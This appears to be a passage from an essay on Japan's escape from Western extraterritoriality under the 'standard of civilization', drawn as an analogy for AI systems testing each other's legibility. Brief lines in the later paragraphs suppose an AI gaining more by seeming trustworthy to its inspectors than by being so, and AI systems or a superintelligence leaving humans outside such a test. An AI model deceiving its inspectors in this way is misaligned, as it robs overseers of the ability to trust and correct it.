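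Much of this test is whether a government can be relied on to meet its legal obligations. States that failed it had to accept extraterritoriality, under which a foreigner accused of a crime on their soil answered to his own country's consul instead of the local courts. Western powers imposed this on China and Japan by treaty in the middle of the nineteenth century.

Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, thinks Gong makes the standard sound far more definite than it was. Jurists of the time couldn't agree on a definition. Thomas Lawrence wrote that "no general rule can be laid down" and left each case to the powers concerned. James Lorimer divided humanity into civilized, barbarous and savage zones but was unsure how far the differences came from race. Lai concludes that diplomats decided case by case according to their own interests, and that talk of civilization mostly disguised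 power politics.

### How Japan got in

Japan spent decades rewriting its laws on Western models and got its treaties revised. Britain agreed on 16 July 1894 to give up its consular courts in Japan within five years, and the other powers followed. Extraterritoriality ended in Japan in 1899 but lasted in China until 1943.

Kayaoglu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, compares the two countries and argues that neither power nor culture explains when Western states gave up their courts. He attributes the timing to whether a country had built a legal system run by the state. This is the best evidence that the test itself affected the outcome. The date of the British treaty also counts against the simplest explanation based on power, since Britain signed about two weeks before Japan declared war on China, and so before Japan had shown that it could win.

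Power also played a part. Miyazaki (2022), in *Master Practitioner of International Law*, lists other explanations from historians, including Japan's growing strength and Britain's worry about Russian expansion in Asia. Lai adds that the new treaties would not take effect for years, and that the powers could have cancelled them if Japan had lost the war or fought it in a way they condemned.

During the war, the examiners proved flexible. In November 1894, Japanese troops massacred civilians at Port Arthur. Thomas Holland, a professor of international law at Oxford, described four days of killing whose victims included women and children, but judged that Japan had otherwise behaved in a manner "worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe". Japan's legal advisers published accounts of the war in French and English that played down the massacre. Miyazaki argues that obeying the rules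 earned a state only ordinary membership, and that high rank took skill in using them, which included presenting violations as lawful. Similarly, an AI could do better by seeming trustworthy to its inspectors than by being trustworthy.

Prejudice affected the terms. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan* reports that the United States signed its new treaty only after Japan accepted a clause exempting laws on labourers and their immigration from the treaty. Admission didn't bring Japan equal treatment. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France forced it to return territory it had won from China, and in 1919 Japan's proposal for a clause on racial equality failed at the Paris Peace Conference.

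Most plausibly, legal reform made Japan eligible, while power affected how strictly others judged its conduct and prejudice limited the benefits of membership. Such a test matters but doesn't decide everything. If AI systems used legibility in the same way, the systems applying the test would also benefit when someone failed it.

The two cases differ in several ways. The civilization test concerned institutions and conduct, which outsiders could observe, whereas legibility concerns inner workings. Examiners also have less discretion when checking a proof that a program will cooperate than when judging whether a nation is civilized. Most importantly, Japan could change what it was tested on. It hired foreign lawyers, wrote new legal codes and built a navy, and within about forty years it was roughly as strong as the states that had judged it. People can't rewrite their brains as checkable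 code, and a superintelligence would probably not wait forty years for them to catch up.
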